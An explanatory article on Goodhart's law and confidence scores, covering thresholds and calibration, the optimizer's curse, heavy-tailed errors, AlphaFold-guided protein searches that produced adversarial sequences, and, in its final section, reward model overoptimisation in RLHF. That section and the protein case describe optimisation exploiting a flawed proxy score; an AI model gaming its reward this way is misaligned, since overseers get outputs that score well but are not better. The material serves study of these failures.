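# Goodhart's law and uncertainty scores in selection, abstention and deferral

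## Confidence scores, selection rules and Goodhart's law

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to an output. It should rise with the chance that the output is right. An uncertainty score carries the same information but should rise as that chance falls. Companies use these scores to pick one answer from many drafts, to decide whether a chatbot should answer a question, and to send doubtful insurance claims or medical images to a person. A selection rule is any procedure that uses such a score to decide what a system keeps, answers, approves or forwards.

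Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people use it to guide their actions. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it to control the economy. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", goes back to Keith Hoskin, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

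A confidence score is a measure in Goodhart's sense, a measurable proxy for what people want, which here is a correct output. A selection rule turns the proxy into a target, to a degree that depends on the selection pressure, meaning how strongly a search, a training process or an incentive favours high scores. Nearly all published figures on the quality of confidence scores describe the base distribution, which is the cases or candidates before any selection by the score. These figures become less reliable when the cases that matter no longer resemble that distribution.

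### Thresholds, coverage and selective risk

The simplest selection rule has one parameter, a threshold t. If the score is at least t, the system gives its answer. If the score is lower, the system either abstains, so that the user gets no answer, or defers, so that a human or another model takes over the case. Two quantities describe how well this works on a set of cases:

Coverage(t) = (cases with score ≥ t) / (all cases)

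Selective risk(t) = (wrong answers with score ≥ t) / (cases with score ≥ t)

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Raising t lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a decision model, a language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each. The confidence score is the probability of the chosen answer.

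| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 2.6% |

An operator who can accept one error in twenty would set the threshold at 0.8 and hand about a third of the cases to staff. Much of the appeal of a threshold is that the operator can adjust this trade-off without retraining the model. Allahyar and colleagues also include "I don't know" in their model's list of answers, and the training data, rather than the operator, determine when the model picks it. An operator can combine the two methods by accepting every "I don't know" and deferring any other case that scores below the threshold.

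The relative costs of errors and human reviews can determine the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs e, a review costs r, and the reviewer is always right. If the system's answer is correct with probability p, letting the system answer costs (1 − p)·e on average, which is less than r when p exceeds 1 − r/e. If an error costs twenty times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.95. This calculation only makes sense if a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right.

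### Calibration and ranking

That property is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin b) · |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

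Ranking is separate from calibration. A score ranks well if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the values are. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for selection because any threshold keeps every answer or none. If a model instead gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, a threshold of 0.985 removes all its errors, even though it reports 98% confidence in answers that are never right. Transforming a score without changing the order of the cases can improve or worsen its calibration, but it doesn't change the achievable combinations of coverage and selective risk.

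Real models show milder versions of the same split. In the sample Allahyar and colleagues report, their own model has a calibration error of 2.0%, and 0.72% of its answers are wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.95. FlexDM, a competitor, has a higher calibration error, 4.4%, but only 0.25% of its answers are such confident errors. FlexDM may simply assign confidence that high less often, and it does worse on an overall measure that combines accuracy and calibration. The 2.0% average also hides a weak area, since the first model's calibration error is 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions.

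The overall measure in that comparison is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability is p and the model reports q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p, so reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty. A scoring rule is proper if truthful reports get the highest expected score, and the standard example is the Brier penalty with its sign reversed.

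Calibration error and the Brier score are averages over the evaluator's sample. A selection rule picks the cases with the highest scores, and a stricter rule picks only the very highest. A score can do very well on average and still be least reliable among the highest-scoring cases.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets up the problem in almost exactly the form of the threshold rule. A regulator wants a high value of a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so it admits only states of the world in which M is at least some threshold c. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms that then break the link between M and G.

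Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If M equals G plus a random error, a high M usually reflects both a high G and an upward error, so when M is high, G will on average be lower than M. Among a hundred drafts of similar quality, the one with the highest confidence score probably has a score that is too high. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds, either because the metric was a simplification that worked only in the familiar range or because the world behaves differently outside that range. A confidence score that is accurate on ordinary questions may be 99% on garbled text unlike anything in the training data, and a search for high scores can select that text.

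In causal Goodhart, a metric is correlated with the goal, but intervening to raise the metric does not improve the goal because the metric does not cause it. Suppose a model phrases its answers firmly when the subject is familiar, and is also more often right on familiar subjects. Instructing it to phrase everything firmly will raise a score based on wording without changing accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for a reward model, a model trained to predict human ratings so that its output can serve as the reward in training. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may give longer answers higher scores, and selecting by its output then yields longer answers that are no better.

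Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. An applicant who knows that a lender approves every file its model scores above 95% can add phrases that raise the score above that threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives in this category, because a regulator who rewards a high metric gives the other party a reason to raise it in a way the regulator did not anticipate.

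These mechanisms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the regressional form tends to appear first, then the causal, the extremal and finally the adversarial. This order makes confidence scores harder to test, because a trial with mild selection will mostly reveal the regressional form, which is the best understood and the easiest to correct.

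### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler published an exact theory of the regressional case under the name "the optimizer's curse". A decision maker has n options with true values μ₁ to μₙ and an unbiased estimate V of each, meaning that each estimate would average out to the true value if the analysis could be repeated many times. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that option's true value is lower than its estimate.

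The proof takes two steps, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out compactly. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

Vᵢ − μᵢ ≥ Vᵢ − μⱼ ≥ Vⱼ − μⱼ

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than j, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than Vᵢ. The last expression averages zero because the estimate for j is unbiased. So the first expression, the disappointment, averages zero or more, even if no individual estimate is flawed.

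The size of the effect has a simple form when all n options have the same true value μ and the estimates carry independent normal noise with standard deviation σ:

E[highest estimate] = μ + σ·e(n), where e(n) = ∫ z · n · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ · φ(z) dz

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, and e(n) is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. e(n) keeps growing slowly as n increases, and is about 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

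Among machine-learning procedures, this applies most directly to best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, each with a true 70% chance of being right, and the confidence score equals that chance plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The winning draft will have a confidence score of about 82.5% on average, but its chance of being right is still 70%. If the deferral rule sends every draft scoring below 80% to a human, a single draft would avoid review 2.3% of the time, while the best of 100 would avoid it 90% of the time.

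The optimizer's curse is worst when all options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values spaced Δ apart and noise of one unit, and the curse shrank as the spacing grew because the truly best option won more often. Their original figures overstated how fast it shrank. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raises the expected disappointment at Δ = 1 from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option wins 73% of the time. At Δ = 2 the corrected figure is 0.21, four times the original. Errors that all options share also reduce the effect. If every draft's score is too high by the same amount, that error doesn't affect which draft wins, though the scores are still too high.

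The problem is worse when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose two equally large groups of candidates have the same true quality, but the noise in their scores is 1 unit for one group and 3 units for the other. Among candidates that score at least 3 units above their true quality, about 117 come from the noisier group for every one from the other. Strong selection therefore favours the candidates whose scores are least reliable. For a confidence score, these are likely to be unfamiliar inputs, which a deferral rule is meant to catch.

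Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimate as the noisy reading that it is and combine it with prior knowledge. If true values vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, the corrected estimate is

m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (V − m)

which pulls every reading back towards m, and pulls harder when the noise is large. This removes the predictable disappointment. If the noise is the same for all candidates, the correction leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so the same one still wins with a more sober number attached. If the noise differs and its size is known, the correction can change the winner for the better. Statisticians have since worked on the related problem of error bars: Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, derive confidence intervals that stay valid for a policy or investment that somebody picked because it had performed best.

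An estimate is unbiased in Smith and Winkler's sense if, for a fixed true value, it is right on average over the possible readings. A calibrated estimate is right on average over the possible true values for a fixed reading, and the corrected estimate achieves this. A score that is perfectly calibrated at every level would therefore stay calibrated after best-of-N selection, provided the candidates are independent draws from the population on which the calibration holds. A winner with a score of 0.93 would then be right 93% of the time, like any other candidate with that score.

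In practice no one has such a score. Evaluators check calibration on ordinary cases in a few broad bins, but a search over many candidates concentrates on the upper edge of the highest bin, where there were few cases to check. Demski and Garrabrant make a related objection to the Bayesian remedy. They argue that the exact calculation is often infeasible and can be trusted only if the prior describes the world well enough, which becomes doubtful once a search has optimised the candidates to score well under that prior.

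### Useless or harmful: the tails of the error

When the noise in the scores is normally distributed, the highest-scoring candidate tends to be worse than its score suggests. But as long as true quality varies between candidates, a higher score still means a better candidate on average. Whether this holds for other kinds of noise depends on how often very large errors occur.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error, and ask what happens to the goal G among the top fraction α of candidates as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. For most of the paper they assume that the error is independent of the goal. Under that assumption, the answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast the probability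 of an error larger than x falls as x grows.

A comparison between a good candidate with G = 1 and a poor one with G = 0 shows why. To reach a threshold m, the good candidate needs an error of at least m − 1 and the poor one needs an error of at least m. The table shows how many times more likely the good candidate is to reach the threshold for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³.

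| Height of the bar | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.95 |
| 10 | about 14,800 | 2.7 | 1.37 |

When the error is normally distributed, a good candidate's advantage over a poor one keeps growing as selection gets stricter, so stricter selection keeps helping. With exponential error the advantage is constant, and once the bar is above the range of the goal, the mix of good and poor candidates stops changing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of the selected candidates then levels off, which is their weak case. With power-law error the advantage disappears, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error, and huge errors are equally likely for good and poor candidates. In their simulation of this case, the average quality of the selected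 candidates first rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. During the drop, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates is negative.

For the power-law case, their rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) risks being counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. A correlation of 0.9 allows picking the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, the corresponding limit is roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), with ε² = 1/ρ² − 1, so a correlation of 0.99 permits selecting about one candidate in fifty billion before the correlation fades. Because the same overall correlation can occur in both cases, one can infer very little from it about how selective it is safe to be.

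The rule of thumb does not always hold. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the goal a power-law distribution, but with a thinner tail than the error's, the harmful effect began only around the top one in four million, whereas the rule would suggest one in 256. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure gets better as selection gets stricter.

When the error is independent of quality, the selected group also cannot be worse on average than an unselected one, because a good candidate is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a poor one. This guarantee does not hold without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. In that case, the expected goal falls without limit as selection tightens.

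Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study what happens when goal and error are dependent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among top candidates still fades to zero, but the goal keeps rising. They call this outcome benign. If large errors go together with low values of the goal, the goal can fall instead. In their example, where the goal is never negative, its expected value shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where m is the selection threshold and a larger b means the error has a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A thinner tail makes the decline faster in this example because any given large error then goes with an even lower value of the goal. A thin tail therefore does not give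 protection by itself when error and goal are dependent.

Researchers disagree about how much harm to expect from optimising a proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, and that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is more careful about when harm follows. In one of his examples, a planner with limited resources values happiness and beauty equally but maximises only happiness. If the planner starts with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If the planner starts with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Whether optimising a proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how bad the neglected part can get.

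It seems hard to keep the error in a confidence score from depending on the quality of the output. Power laws do not apply literally, because correctness is all or nothing and the score usually lies between 0 and 1. But the largest possible overestimate is a score near 1 on a wrong answer, so the biggest upward errors occur on the worst outputs. Their effect depends on how many wrong answers score near 1 and whether the selection rule picks them.

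### A blind spot of one in a thousand

A blind spot is a set of inputs or outputs for which the confidence score is high but the model is usually wrong. Suppose a blind spot makes up 0.1% of all candidates. Its members always get the top score, and 90% of them are wrong. Of the other 99.9% of candidates, 20% pass the threshold, and 3% of those are wrong.

Start with single cases, each of which either passes the threshold or goes to a human. The blind spot contributes 0.001 to the cases that pass, and the ordinary cases contribute 0.999 × 0.2 = 0.1998, which makes a coverage of 0.2008. The wrong answers among them are 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 from the blind spot and 0.1998 × 0.03 = 0.005994 from the rest. The selective risk is therefore

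(0.0009 + 0.005994) / 0.2008 ≈ 3.4%

The blind spot raises the error rate from 3% to 3.4%. An auditor who checked 1,000 accepted answers would find about 34 errors. Four or five would come from the blind spot, and the auditor would have little reason to group them together. The blind spot changes the expected calibration error by at most 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09 of a percentage point.

Now let the system draw N independent candidates for every question and keep the one with the highest score. A single blind-spot candidate in the pool is enough to win, because it always has the top score. The chance that the pool contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. If there is none, the winner is an ordinary candidate that passed the threshold and is wrong 3% of the time. (With 100 candidates or more, the chance that no candidate passes is negligible.)

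For N = 100, the chance of a blind-spot winner is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, and the error rate is

0.095 × 0.9 + 0.905 × 0.03 ≈ 11%

For N = 1,000, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632, and the error rate is

0.632 × 0.9 + 0.368 × 0.03 ≈ 58%

| Selection rule | Chance that the accepted answer is from the blind spot | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on single cases | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 11% |
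| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 58% |
| Best of 10,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Only the number of candidates changes between the first row and the last. The model and each candidate's score stay the same, and nobody tries to deceive anyone. From 777 candidates onwards, the accepted answer is more likely wrong than right, even though it has the highest confidence score the system can give.

The result depends on the expected number of bad candidates in the pool, which is N times the size of the blind spot. Shrinking the blind spot to a tenth of its size lets the operator draw ten times as many candidates at about the same error rate. But drawing more candidates usually takes much less work than finding and repairing blind spots.

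The example assumes that blind-spot candidates appear at the same rate for every question. If instead one question in a thousand lay wholly inside the blind spot and the rest were free of it, best-of-1,000 would be wrong only about 3.1% of the time, because drawing more candidates for the other questions would never produce a blind-spot candidate. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, and evaluating one output per question can't distinguish the two cases.

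Ordinary testing is a weak defence. To have a 95% chance of including even one member of a 0.1% blind spot, an evaluator needs about 3,000 random labelled cases, and could easily dismiss a single error among them as chance. Unless selection strength is limited, keeping the error rate of best-of-1,000 below 4% would require shrinking the blind spot to about one candidate in 100,000. The evaluator would then need about 300,000 labelled cases for the same 95% chance of including one of its members.

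## Protein design with AlphaFold's confidence as the target

The numbers in the blind-spot example were made up. Protein designers have searched for proteins with high confidence scores and then produced the highest-scoring ones in a laboratory, which let them measure how reliable those scores were.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most natural proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape that largely determines what they do. AlphaFold2, a neural network that Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment.

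AlphaFold also estimates how accurate its prediction is. For each amino acid, a score called pLDDT estimates how well the distances to nearby atoms in the predicted structure would match those in the real one. It runs from 0 to 100 (some papers rescale it to 0 to 1), and researchers usually average it over the whole chain. A second score, pTM, estimates the TM-score, which measures how similar the overall predicted shape is to the real one. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1, and two structures that score above 0.5 generally have the same fold.

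Both scores estimate how close the prediction would come to an experimental structure, which presupposes that the protein has one. For a designer they are a proxy, because cells must also be able to produce the chain, and it must fold as intended and stay dissolved rather than clump together. Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026) point out in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* that AlphaFold was not trained to predict expression, aggregation or stability.

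### The search

Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, wanted new proteins in which several identical chains assemble into a symmetric ring. They specified only the length of the chain and the number of copies, and left the shape to a search:

1. Start with a random sequence of amino acids.
2. Make a small random change to the sequence.
3. Give AlphaFold the required number of copies and compute a loss from its prediction. The loss combines pLDDT, pTM and a symmetry term, which is the standard deviation of the distances between the centres of neighbouring chains. In a perfectly regular ring this term is zero.
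4. Accept or reject the change according to the loss, and go back to step 2.

*Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* (An, Hicks and colleagues, 2023) describes the second and fourth steps in more detail for a closely related search from the same institute. Each iteration replaces one to three amino acids. The search then applies the Metropolis criterion, which always accepts a change that lowers the loss and accepts a change that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). A larger T raises this probability. Accepting some changes that raise the loss helps the search escape from sequences that no small change can improve.

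For chains of 65 to 130 amino acids, the searches by Wicky and colleagues typically reached a confident, symmetric prediction within a few hundred steps, which took one to seven days of processor time, depending on the number of copies of the chain.

A few hundred steps apply far more selection pressure than best-of-N with N in the hundreds, because each step builds on the changes already accepted. If one random change in ten improves the score, 300 steps would collect about 30 improvements. Drawing complete sets of 30 changes at random, it would take around 10³⁰ draws to find one in which every change was an improvement. The search can therefore reach sequences that random sampling would never produce and that are unlike anything in AlphaFold's training data.

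### The first 150 designs

Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with both pLDDT and pTM above 0.7 and inserted their genes into *E. coli* bacteria, a standard way to produce a protein. Almost none gave a significant amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. A few were marginally soluble, but none of these had both the intended number of chains and an optical spectrum consistent with the predicted structure.

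The researchers suspected that the search had overfitted to AlphaFold and produced adversarial sequences, which get a confident prediction despite having unrealistic physical properties. They compared this to a known effect in image recognition, where searching for the input that most strongly activates a classifier tends to produce unrealistic images. An and colleagues found flaws in their own raw sequences that a protein chemist could recognise. Large patches of the surface were hydrophobic, which makes proteins stick to one another in water, and the amino acids often suited a different local structure from the predicted one.

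The failure could have meant that the predicted shapes were impossible. To test this, Wicky and colleagues kept each backbone, the path the chain follows through space, and discarded the amino acid sequence. They then used ProteinMPNN, a separate neural network, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, had trained this network on experimental structures to predict the amino acids from the backbone. Given a natural protein's backbone, ProteinMPNN predicts the natural amino acid at 52.4% of positions, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta, an older physics-based program.

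Wicky and colleagues now used AlphaFold only to check whether each new sequence would fold into the old backbone. They tested 96 of the sequences that passed, and 71 expressed well, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre. (Dauparas and colleagues, who report the same experiment, count 73 soluble designs.) Fifty designs were about the right size for the intended assembly, and a more precise measurement confirmed the correct number of chains for at least 21. Of the 71 that expressed well, 54 kept their local structure when heated to 95 °C.

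The researchers also tried to crystallise 19 designs and obtained structures for seven. The typical distance between corresponding backbone atoms in the design and the crystal was 0.6 ångström, less than half the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The search had found workable shapes, but the sequences it had assigned to them caused the failure.

### The score as a filter and as a target

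The two rounds of testing differed in several ways.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the sequence | search on AlphaFold's confidence | ProteinMPNN |
| AlphaFold evaluations | hundreds in succession | 24 to 48 separate sequences per backbone |
| Required confidence | pLDDT and pTM above 0.7 | pLDDT above 0.75 |
| Required match to the original backbone | none | within 1.5 ångström |
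| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Median soluble yield | 9 mg per litre | 247 mg per litre |

Sequences from both rounds had high AlphaFold confidence, but those from the first almost never gave usable protein, while those from the second did about three times in four. In the first round, the search adjusted the whole sequence to raise the confidence score. In the second, the score was used only to filter candidates that ProteinMPNN had generated without it. Choosing the best of 48 independent candidates also favors those whose scores are raised by noise, but under the normal model of the optimizer's curse this adds only about 2.2 standard deviations to the winner's score.

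The sequence generator changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this change of role. ProteinMPNN was trained on proteins that researchers had managed to produce and study, so a high proportion of its sequences might have been soluble even without a filter. All 96 designs in the second round had passed the AlphaFold check, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the check contributed.

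Dauparas and colleagues provide some evidence that the generator matters a lot. They also tested ring-shaped proteins whose backbones came from Rosetta rather than from a search on AlphaFold's confidence. With Rosetta's sequences, 40% of the designs were soluble and none was confirmed to have the correct number of chains. With ProteinMPNN's sequences, 88% were soluble and 27.7% were confirmed to have the correct number. So ProteinMPNN can also rescue designs that didn't come from such a search. But 40% soluble is much better than the "virtually none" among designs that did, which suggests that the search was harmful too. This comparison is rough, since the shapes were different. Rosetta is also an imperfect baseline, because it looks for the sequence with the lowest calculated energy and so optimises a proxy too.

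A cleaner test would keep the generator fixed and vary only the selection pressure. One could draw 10, 1,000 and 100,000 ProteinMPNN sequences for the same backbone, produce the sequence with the highest AlphaFold confidence from each batch, and see whether the yield falls as the batches get larger.

### A second predictor as a check

Better evidence for the overfitting explanation comes from RoseTTAFold, another neural network that predicts protein structures. Wicky and colleagues ran an updated version of it on both sets of sequences. It failed to predict structures confidently for most of the original sequences but succeeded for almost all of the ProteinMPNN ones. If the original sequences had encoded their shapes, a second good network should have predicted many of those shapes too. Their high scores seem to have depended largely on peculiarities of AlphaFold.

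Such a check helps because a fresh estimate with an independent error is not subject to the optimizer's curse. Here, RoseTTAFold would have flagged most of the failures before anyone ordered DNA.

The errors of two predictors are never fully independent, however. RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold were trained on largely the same archive of structures, and comparing their predictions can't reveal a mistake that both make. If a designer added RoseTTAFold's confidence to the loss, it would no longer work as a check, because the search would look for sequences that exploit both networks. Using RoseTTAFold only to discard candidates also favors sequences that exploit its errors, but much less than a search of hundreds of steps would.

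Two predictors can also disagree about a sound design. *AlphaDesign* (Jendrusch, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked its designs with ESMFold, a predictor built on a language model of protein sequences. Among designed pairs of different chains, 79.5% passed according to AlphaFold and 60.0% according to ESMFold. The researchers attribute this gap partly to ESMFold being worse at predicting complexes of several chains. They also cite earlier work in which ESMFold predicted the intended structure even for poor sequences, so its agreement is not conclusive either.

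### How well confidence predicts success without a search

Garcia and colleagues tested how well several confidence scores separated successful protein designs from failures, which gives a baseline for judging what the search did to the score. They collected 614 single-chain designs from 11 studies published between 2012 and 2021, then removed 44 whose structures might have been in AlphaFold's training data. All of the designs came from Rosetta-based methods, so nobody had optimised them for AlphaFold's confidence. A design counted as a success if it expressed, was soluble, stayed a single chain and had the intended local structure.

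They report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores better than a randomly chosen failure. This is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The pLDDT of AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold2, was the least informative for this purpose at 0.60, although AlphaFold 3 was the newest and most accurate structure predictor. ESMFold's pLDDT was the most informative, at 0.72.

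A score of this quality can still save money. Keeping the half of the designs with the highest average pLDDT from AlphaFold2 and ESMFold raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. As a threshold rule, this cut coverage to 50% and reduced selective risk from 61% to 43%. The discarded half would have had a success rate of about 21%, so the filter also removed roughly a quarter of the good designs.

No single pLDDT threshold worked across different kinds of shapes. Failed designs with an easily predictable shape often had a higher pLDDT than successful designs with a hard-to-predict one. Some designs with a pLDDT above 82 were soluble but did not have the intended local structure.

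Combining all the scores in one statistical model brought no significant improvement over ESMFold alone, in contrast with the RoseTTAFold result. A second predictor seems to add little on ordinary designs because the scores overlap and share many of their errors. It becomes much more useful after a search has exploited the first predictor, so a designer who judged cross-checking by ordinary designs would underestimate its value.

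### Insensitivity to harmful mutations

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) deliberately damaged the sequences of 200 proteins with known structures, for example by replacing small hydrophobic amino acids with large polar ones. They concentrated the changes near the middle of each sequence, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core. They then compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each damaged sequence with its prediction for the original.

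The average single-chain protein still had the same predicted fold with 40% of its amino acids replaced. AlphaFold 3's overall ranking score fell slowly, from an average of 0.73 across all the proteins with 5% of the sequence replaced to 0.62 with 20% replaced. Researchers commonly treat scores above 0.6 as high confidence. Deletions lowered the score more, to 0.48 with 10% of the amino acids missing. ESMFold's predictions changed much more between 20% and 40% replacement, although nobody knows whether those changes were correct.

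Feldman and colleagues think AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on recognising structures from its training data. In support, they found that its confidence in single-chain proteins rose with the protein's structural similarity to the closest training structure, with a correlation of 0.39. Similarity in amino acid sequence made almost no difference. If confidence partly measures how familiar a shape is, a search can raise it by moving towards a familiar shape, even when the sequence would not fold into that shape.

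Feldman and colleagues didn't produce the damaged proteins, so some of the milder mutations may be harmless. Proteins seem unlikely to tolerate the heavier ones, which the researchers chose to be as disruptive as possible. A bigger problem with applying the result to design is that AlphaFold 3 also received alignments of related sequences, which may have kept its prediction from changing. Design searches usually give AlphaFold only the new sequence, because an invented protein has no relatives. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about why the 150 designs failed.

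Feldman and colleagues also studied a much milder form of selection. Researchers commonly generate five predictions for a protein and keep the one with the highest confidence. On 100 proteins, this method picked the most accurate prediction only 16% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the measure of accuracy. Random choice would pick it 20% of the time. The average loss in accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.02 on the TM-score, presumably because the five predictions were usually very similar, but it reached 0.17 in the worst cases. Confidence is better at showing which proteins are hard to predict than at choosing between several predictions for the same protein.

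### A method that still optimises confidence

The 2022 fix is now routine. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* describes the general workflow as generating a backbone, using a separate network to find sequences for it, and checking with a structure predictor whether those sequences fold into that backbone. Many designers now generate the backbone with a diffusion model and no longer use AlphaFold's confidence to guide the search.

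AlphaDesign, the method of Jendrusch and colleagues, still searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which maintains a pool of sequences and favors those with high pLDDT and low predicted error in the relative positions of amino acids. The algorithm lowers a sequence's fitness score if the protein's radius is too large, and it never uses cysteine, an amino acid that can interfere with production. The search stops once a sequence reaches a fitness threshold chosen by the user, which limits the selection pressure. A second network, trained on natural structures, then replaces the whole sequence, and the researchers discard any result that AlphaFold or ESMFold does not predict will fold as designed.

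The raw sequences had the same weakness as those from 2022. Their ESMFold-predicted structures matched the intended ones less well as the proteins got larger. Replacing the sequences improved the match for 92.2% of single-chain designs and raised predicted solubility for 98.6%. These results are computer predictions, so Jendrusch and colleagues also tested the method on a practical task, designing small proteins to block a bacterial toxin called RcaT.

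For this task, the researchers added a filter for predicted solubility. Of 88 designs, 17 (19%) significantly inhibited the toxin in living bacteria. This rate isn't comparable with the solubility figures of Wicky and colleagues, because a design had to work inside a cell to count. Twenty-nine of the 88 designs were also toxic to the bacteria, which lowered their measured activity. The researchers then tried to produce the 11 most active designs and purified seven. One of these was probably unfolded on its own, and the other six had roughly the predicted local structure.

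AlphaFold's predictions were still informative at this last stage. Of the 61 designs that had 50 amino acids and targeted only this toxin, eight had final sequences whose predicted structures were within 1 ångström of the intended ones. On average, those eight inhibited the toxin more strongly than the other 53. AlphaFold had been used to create the backbones, but not to write the final sequences it was now used to check.

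## Uncertainty penalties on learned reward models

In protein design, a second structure predictor revealed sequences that scored well because of errors in the first. Researchers who train language models have tried a similar idea, but they use the extra predictors during the search itself. They train several reward models, treat disagreement among them as an uncertainty score, and lower the reward of outputs where that score is high. Training then steers the language model away from those outputs.

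### Reward model overoptimisation

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards r determine the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

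The developers then either use best-of-N or train the language model to produce high-reward answers, usually with the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how optimising against a learned reward model goes wrong. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on these labels. When they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimisation.

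They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that the optimised and the original model assign to the optimised model's answers. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

Best-of-N: R = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

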